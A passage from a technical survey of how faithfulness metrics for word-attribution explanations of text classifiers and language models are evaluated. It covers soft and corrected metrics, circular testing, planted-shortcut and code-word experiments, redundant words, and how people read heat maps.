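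Zhao and Aletras compared the metrics by diagnosticity, Chan and colleagues' measure of how often a metric rates a real attribution as more faithful than a random one. The soft metrics scored higher than the ordinary ones, at 52.9% against 39.4% for comprehensiveness and 46.2% against 34.9% for sufficiency. However, soft sufficiency still failed to rate the real attribution higher in more than half the pairs.

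Huang and Chan identify a bias that may have contributed to this in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. The scores determine how many words are kept, as well as which ones. In their version, which keeps or zeroes whole embeddings, a word with score sᵢ is kept with probability sᵢ, so a text of m words with an average score of π keeps mπ words on average. A method with larger scores keeps more words and can look better for that reason alone.

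To see the effect in the running example, suppose a sparse method gives "Charming" 0.6, "warm" 0.4 and the other words 0, while an uninformative method gives all five words 0.9. The example uses deletion instead of zeroing, and the results are exact averages over all possible random removals.

| Scores (invented example) | Expected words kept or removed | Average probability when keeping words by score | Average drop when removing words by score |
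|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse: 0.6, 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 0.801 | 0.297 |
| Uniform: 0.9 for every word | 4.5 | 0.880 | 0.379 |
| Uniform, reduced to 0.2 for every word | 1.0 | 0.589 | 0.086 |

The uniform scores beat the sparse ones on both metrics, even though they give every word the same score. But when both methods keep or remove one word on average, the sparse scores are clearly better. The uncorrected metrics therefore penalise sparsity, and this penalty appears as a difference in faithfulness.

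Huang and Chan's correction raises each score to a power α, chosen so that the average of sᵢ^α equals a fixed target π. They repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and calculate the area under the resulting curve. On film reviews with Llama, the original metric kept an expected 80 words with random scores, compared with 18 to 21 with four gradient-based methods. Random scores also had the second-highest soft sufficiency of the eight methods compared. After the correction, they ranked last on the film reviews for both Llama and Mistral.

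Soft comprehensiveness remained less convincing. On SST-2, random scores had the highest corrected value of all nine methods for one of the two models and the second-highest for the other. Controlling the number of words was therefore not enough to make this metric reliably distinguish real attributions from random scores.

The correction also works poorly for very sparse explanations. A score of exactly zero stays at zero for any positive α, so the sparse method in the example can never keep more than two of the five words. It cannot reach a target of 0.5, let alone 0.95. LIME with a small K and conformity leave-one-out have the same problem. Such methods should be compared only at targets that all of them can reach.

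The uncorrected metrics are still used. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) includes both among its main tests of a new attribution method. It reports that the method also led on several other perturbation metrics, so score size is less likely to explain the whole advantage.

### When the method and the test are the same

Many faithfulness metrics measure almost the same thing as leave-one-out. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, argue that any such metric can also define an explanation, the one that scores best on it. They state that leave-one-out is optimal for the top-word flip and for a version of the correlation metric.

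When words are ranked by how much deleting each one lowers the predicted class's probability, the top-word flip checks whether deleting the highest-ranked word changes the decision. With two classes, it does if deleting any single word would. With three, this can fail. Suppose a text has class probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Deleting word A changes them to 0.37, 0.38 and 0.25, and deleting word B changes them to 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. Word B ranks higher because deleting it lowers the first class's probability more, but only deleting word A changes the decision.

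Zhou and Shah optimised comprehensiveness and sufficiency together by building rankings one word at a time and keeping the 100 best partial rankings at each step. On SST with a RoBERTa classifier, comprehensiveness was 0.740 for their search, 0.682 for LIME, 0.612 for SHAP and 0.509 for leave-one-out. The search also had the best sufficiency. They ask why anyone would use LIME if scoring well on these metrics were the same as being faithful.

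One reason to doubt these scores is that a search may exploit quirks of the classifier that have little to do with its normal behaviour. Zhou and Shah found no strong evidence of this, and their rankings also did well on average on several other metrics. But those metrics also relied on removing words and running the same classifier, so they were not fully independent checks.

Hase and colleagues obtained similar results with parallel local search, which starts from ten random sets of words and repeatedly makes small changes, keeping those that improve the score. For an ordinary BERT on BoolQ, it reached a comprehensiveness of 0.728, compared with 0.520 for LIME. Even random search beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. These methods kept whichever candidates did best on the test, so their success shows how much direct optimisation helps.

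The same issue affects infidelity, which is the average squared difference between the change in output that an explanation predicts and the change that occurs when someone alters the input. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) shows that many existing methods minimise infidelity, each for a different kind of alteration. Sarpong and Commey explain that, for any fixed choice of alterations, the best attribution is the solution of a least-squares problem. The choice of alterations can therefore determine which method scores best. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) identifies at least three settings that a user must choose in faithfulness metrics and warns that this leaves room for manipulation. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) argues that some of these metrics mainly measure how closely an explanation method resembles the test.

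Circularity is harmless if the aim is to find which deletions lower the probability most, because an optimal search finds exactly those. It becomes a problem when someone uses the result as independent evidence of what the classifier relied on. It would also distort a comparison between confidence and conformity leave-one-out, since measuring drops in probability favours confidence, while counting neighbours would favour conformity. Counting decision flips does not fully solve this, because with two classes the softmax decision changes exactly when the probability crosses one half.

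Using a different removal operator in the test than in the explanation reduces the overlap between the two. Retraining the classifier reduces it further, because the explanation method never ran the new classifiers. But it shows only whether the highlighted words carry information about the label, and the original classifier may not have used that information. Randomising the weights can expose scores that barely depend on the classifier, though a useless method could still pass if its scores change with every small difference in the weights. Tests with planted evidence avoid the circularity most directly, because the experimenter knows which words should matter before any attribution method runs.

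## Are sparser explanations more faithful?

An explanation can mark words that the decision does not depend on, or leave out words that it does. Making a heat map sparser usually reduces the first error but can increase the second, so its effect on faithfulness depends on which words lose their colour.

Precision and recall measure the two errors separately. Let T be the set of words the decision depends on and H the set of highlighted words. Then

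precision = |H ∩ T| / |H|,

recall = |H ∩ T| / |T|.

Suppose a classifier's decision depends on two words. A map that highlights only one of them has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. A map that highlights both, along with four irrelevant words, has a precision of 0.33 and a recall of 1. The first map is sparser, but it omits a word the classifier relied on.

For an ordinary classifier, nobody knows T. Researchers have therefore set up classifiers for which they know at least part of it.

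### Words that cannot matter

*Can I Trust the Explainer?* (2019) uses a network that first selects some words and then predicts from those alone, so the other words contribute nothing. A selected word counts as clearly relevant if it changes the prediction by more than a high threshold. The test leaves out the remaining selected words because they may be relevant or noise. A faithful ranking should place every clearly relevant word above every unselected one.

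The thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports results for a network that predicts ratings from beer reviews. For aroma ratings, LIME's top-ranked word contributed nothing to the prediction in 14.79% of cases. The same was true in 12.95% of cases for L2X, which trains a second network to pick out important words. In those cases, even a one-word explanation, the sparsest possible, would have been entirely wrong. KernelSHAP ranked an average of one irrelevant word ahead of a clearly relevant one for two of the three rated aspects, but nine for the third.

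### Planted shortcuts

Few deployed classifiers select words in this way. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, instead plant the evidence in the training data of ordinary classifiers. Their protocol has six steps:

1. Choose a type of shortcut, such as a single token that determines the class.
2. Insert the shortcut into copies of real texts, label them as the shortcut dictates, and add them to the training data. Also build a test set in which every text contains the shortcut.
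3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data. Both should do about equally well on the original test set.
4. Verify that the first classifier relies on the shortcut.
5. Rank the words of the planted test texts with each attribution method.
6. Check how near the top the shortcut tokens come.

Bastings and colleagues used tokens that never occur in the original texts, and their planted examples made each dataset 20% larger. In the simplest type of shortcut, one token means class 0 and another means class 1. In the second type, these tokens determine the class only if a third token is present. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the class. For the second and third types, they scattered single tokens through some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that the classifier could not rely on one token alone.

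The experiments used a BiLSTM and BERT on SST, IMDB film reviews and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. Classifiers trained on the mixed data got at least 99.7% of the test texts with the planted shortcut right, while those trained on the original data got 50%, which is chance. The shortcut was therefore necessary and sufficient for near-perfect accuracy. Accuracy on the original test sets fell by at most 0.6 percentage points on average.

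The main metric is the share of the k top-ranked words that are shortcut tokens, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. With this k, precision equals recall because each shortcut token a method misses means one irrelevant word in the top k. The table shows the lowest and highest values over the three datasets.

| Attribution method | Classifier | One-token shortcut | Two-token shortcuts |
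|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | BERT | 0.99 | 0.87 to 1.00 |
| Length of the gradient | BiLSTM | 0.37 to 1.00 | 0.50 to 0.56 |
| Gradient times embedding | BERT | 0.29 to 0.59 | 0.31 to 0.58 |
| Gradient times embedding | BiLSTM | 1.00 | 0.35 to 0.92 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | BERT | 0.98 to 1.00 | 0.59 to 0.88 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | BiLSTM | 1.00 | 0.66 to 0.85 |

The gradient times the embedding, the gradient score that Wallace and colleagues used in 2018, found the one-token shortcut every time in the BiLSTM but less than 60% of the time in BERT. A map of this score for BERT could therefore be sparse and still highlight the wrong words.

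The best method for BERT, the length of the gradient, gives a positive score to every word with a nonzero gradient. It therefore leaves out almost no words, yet its ranking was nearly perfect. Bastings and colleagues did not measure how its scores were distributed across words. For both gradient methods, it made little difference whether they took the gradient of the probability or of the logit. This fits the argument that, with two classes, the factor p(1 − p) is the same for every word and so cannot change the ranking.

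Bastings and colleagues also report the mean rank, which is how far down the ranking a reader has to go, on average, to find every shortcut token. For the BiLSTM on Wikipedia comments, the length of the gradient had a precision of 0.54 on the shortcut that needs a third token, but a mean rank of 26. It typically put one of the two tokens near the top and the other far down, so a map of only the first few words would typically have left out the second token.

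Some of these errors come from sampling. On the one-token shortcut in Wikipedia comments, LIME's precision for BERT rose from 0.67 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000.

All the results come from one training run per classifier, and the tests did not include leave-one-out or KernelSHAP. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) objects that studies with planted shortcuts have covered only extreme cases. This is fair because a token that fully determines the class is easier to find than a natural clue such as "sleeping" in SNLI. But as Sarpong and Commey point out, a planted shortcut shows what the model relies on, which human highlights cannot do.

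The experiment also did not test what happens when either of two words is enough on its own, because both tokens of every two-token shortcut were necessary.

### Code words in an instruction

Delaunay's experiment with code words such as "velvet" covers this case. Without the rule in the question, the model would give the patient note a probability below 0.02 of being "immediate". The attribution method deletes words from the note but leaves the rule in place.

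This requires no retraining, but the model has to follow the rules. The smallest of the four models in the attribution test followed only 33.7% of them, and the others followed 88.4% to 94.2%. Delaunay scored the explanations only where the model had followed the rule.

In the table, "found" is the share of code words among the k top-ranked words, where k is again the number of code words. "Weight" is the code words' share of the total positive score.

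| Rule | Evaluations | Leave-one-out: found, weight | LIME: found, weight | KernelSHAP: found, weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One decisive word | 22 | 100%, 77% | 100%, 84% | 100%, 87% |
| Either of two words is enough | 28 | 71%, 74% | 89%, 60% | 100%, 88% |
| Any of three words is enough | 28 | 64%, 65% | 57%, 55% | 100%, 81% |
| Both of two words are necessary | 26 | 100%, 80% | 98%, 69% | 100%, 78% |

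When one word was decisive, every method ranked it first, as expected, since deleting it cut the probability of "immediate" from about 0.98 to below 0.01. But leave-one-out still put 23% of its positive weight on words that the rule makes irrelevant, and KernelSHAP put 13% on them. At a threshold of 0.05, that is enough to highlight up to four extra words for leave-one-out and two for KernelSHAP.

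Deleting the words that get extra weight may still shift the classifier's confidence slightly, so that weight is an error only if the attribution map is supposed to explain the decision.

With two interchangeable words, leave-one-out missed 16 of 56 code words. Its maps were about as focused as with one decisive word, placing 74% of their weight on the code words compared with 77%, even though they more often left out half the evidence. LIME's maps were more diffuse, with less of their weight on the code words, but more complete, finding 89% of the code words compared with 71% for leave-one-out.

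When both words were necessary, leave-one-out found all of them and put slightly more of its weight on them than KernelSHAP did. Leave-one-out therefore fails because words are redundant, not because of how many are involved. Switching KernelSHAP to log-odds lowered the share of words it found to 98% when both were necessary, and spread its weight slightly more under every rule except the three-word one.

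The evaluation counts overstate the amount of independent evidence because they pool answers from four models and two question formats. A random ranking found none of the code words under the two-word either-or rule but 40.5% under the three-word rule. These results would be unlikely if each evaluation had its own note and random order. The 40.5% is also the baseline for leave-one-out's 64%.

It is also unclear how Delaunay selected the answers. Delaunay says the results cover all the answers that followed a rule. But the three models that followed the rules more often broke only about 10, 15 and 20 of their 172 rules. Even if all those failures involved the one-word rule, which applied to 32 answers per model, at least about 51 answers that followed it would remain across the three models, and the table has 22. KernelSHAP's perfect recovery is still strong evidence that it handles redundancy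 better than leave-one-out, because both methods were tested on the same answers.

### When either word is enough

An example shows why leave-one-out misses redundant words. The table compares two classifiers whose predictions for "Superb, flawless, quiet film" depend only on "superb" and "flawless". One classifier needs just one of these words, whichever it is, and the other needs both.

| Invented example | Either word is enough | Both words are necessary |
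|---|---|---|
| Probability of "positive" with both words | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| Probability with one of them | 0.990 | 0.030 |
| Probability with neither | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Leave-one-out score of each word | 0.005 | 0.965 |
| Shapley value of each word | 0.488 | 0.488 |

In the either-or case, "superb" and "flawless" each score 0.005, although deleting both would lower the probability by 0.975. If deleting "quiet" disturbed the sentence and lowered the probability by 0.010, "quiet" would get half the total weight, and "superb" and "flawless" would get a quarter each. A map that kept only the strongest word would then show "quiet" and omit both words that matter. Conformity leave-one-out can give redundant words a score of exactly zero, which is one reason for its lower recall.

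An explanation that names only "superb" does better on sufficiency, which is nearly perfect because that word alone keeps the probability at 0.990. But its comprehensiveness is only 0.005. A reader might wrongly conclude that the review would have been classified as negative without "superb", when the minimal flip set contains both words.

Other fields had described the same problem earlier. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) illustrates it with a network whose output stops rising once either of two inputs is on. When both are on, switching one off changes nothing and the gradient is zero, so replacing leave-one-out with a gradient does not help. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) constructs pairs of features in which either one is enough, and its standard for a good explanation is equal credit for both. Equal credit isn't sufficient, though, because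 leave-one-out meets that standard for "superb" and "flawless" while giving both almost no credit.

*RUDDER* (2018), a paper on reinforcement learning, states that integrated gradients can detect redundant inputs that removing one input at a time would miss. But a method that solves this problem in principle can still rank words badly in a real network. In tests by Bastings and colleagues, the best version of integrated gradients for BERT found between 47% and 99% of the planted tokens, depending on the dataset and shortcut.

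Shapley values recover redundant words because they also measure what each word adds when the other is absent. However, the last row of the table is the same for both classifiers. Delaunay notes that two symmetric words split the credit equally under either rule. A reader of the Shapley map would therefore know which words matter but not whether deleting one would change the decision. Deletion tests or scores for pairs of words can show this.

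### Agreement with human highlights

When there is no planted rule to check against, the map that best matches what a person would highlight isn't necessarily the most faithful. On Delaunay's three-way e-SNLI question, leave-one-out matched human highlights best but was the least comprehensive of the four methods. The table shows the same result for the yes-or-no question.

| Question (e-SNLI) | Measure | Leave-one-out | KernelSHAP | Random |
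|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, neutral or contradiction | Agreement with human highlights | 0.591 | 0.565 | 0.216 |
| Entailment, neutral or contradiction | Comprehensiveness | 0.591 | 0.658 | 0.195 |
| Definitely true, yes or no | Agreement with human highlights | 0.583 | 0.527 | 0.221 |
| Definitely true, yes or no | Comprehensiveness | 0.466 | 0.563 | 0.156 |

The value 0.591 appears twice by coincidence. Leave-one-out also agreed best with the sentences that Delaunay wrote into the emergency notes to be medically decisive, and it again had the lowest comprehensiveness of the four attribution methods on both questions.

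According to Delaunay, most of the emergency notes contain only one or two decisive signs, so deleting a key word has a direct effect. Shapley methods spread the credit over all the words that occur together. The differences in agreement are small, especially the 2.6 points on the first question, and Delaunay gives no measure of their uncertainty. Comprehensiveness is also an imperfect measure of faithfulness, since it favours methods that test the removal of several words at once. Still, the pattern is consistent enough to show that agreement with people cannot replace a faithfulness test. Sarpong and Commey describe the reverse gap in the ERASER benchmark, where methods that score well on faithfulness tests often miss the words people marked as evidence.

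One emergency note shows how hard it is to tell an error from an accurate but surprising result. The patient has been having a seizure for over five minutes and is also in shock, with a blood pressure of 68/40 and "clammy" skin. Either condition alone justifies the label "immediate". Leave-one-out gave "seizing" 0.20 and no other word more than 0.05. KernelSHAP gave "seizing" 0.27 and "clammy" 0.09. But it also gave 0.22 to "emergency", from "emergency department", and 0.05 to "insists", from a sentence about a relative who wants the patient seen first.

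Delaunay had added the sentence containing "insists" as a distraction, so a doctor would call highlighting that word a mistake. But as with "terribly" in the film reviews, the model may have wrongly relied on the word, in which case the explanation was right to highlight it. This note had no planted rule, so the highlights alone can't show whether the error lies in the model or the explanation.

### How readers interpret highlighted words

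Fewer highlights do not necessarily help people understand a classifier. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (2022) showed people selected parts of film reviews and asked them to predict the model's label. When the selection was 10% of the text, they were right 61% of the time, compared with 63% for randomly chosen text of the same length. The paper suggests that the benefit of showing more text levels off only at around 40%. Unlike in this study, readers of a heat map can still see the uncoloured words, but the result is a reason not to assume that the shortest explanation is the clearest. According to *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, the choice between dense and sparse heat maps remains unsettled without large user studies.

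Readers also misjudge the colours. In Schuff and colleagues' study using random colours on English reviews, colour had by far the largest effect on how important people thought a word was to the model. But with colour held constant, their ratings rose with word length up to about eight letters and were lower in longer sentences. Words with strong positive or negative sentiment also got higher ratings. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people partly answered the easier question of which words they themselves would use to judge the sentiment.

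This tendency can hide both kinds of error. One participant gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7, unsure why punctuation would matter to the model. If the model had relied on the full stop, that reader would have dismissed a correct highlight. A reader may also treat an uncoloured "superb" as important because it sounds important, or take a coloured one as proof that the model reasons sensibly.

People rated the same colour lower when more of the other words in the sentence had stronger colours, so adding or removing highlights changes how readers see the words whose colours stay the same. Some participants also treated a very light colour as no colour, though the evidence for this is a few written comments, not a measured effect. One of them gave a faintly coloured symbol the lowest rating because it had "no color code around it at all". If this is common, many of the small scores in a crowded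 map do little harm, but redundant words with scores near zero look as if the model had ignored them.

Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers, using a fact-checking task, and then with 60 people who saw real integrated-gradients scores on English reviews. Word length affected the ratings in all three studies. The effect of the other words' colours appeared in both English studies but not in the German one, and the effect of sentiment appeared only in the first. (They did not test sentiment in German.)

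The third study also tried two remedies. The bar charts probably removed the effect of word length, because every word gets a bar of the same width. Adjusting the colours to compensate for the predicted misreadings removed the drift in people's ratings during the experiment, but introduced a different distortion by word length. Neither remedy stopped people from judging a word by how strongly the other words in the sentence were marked.
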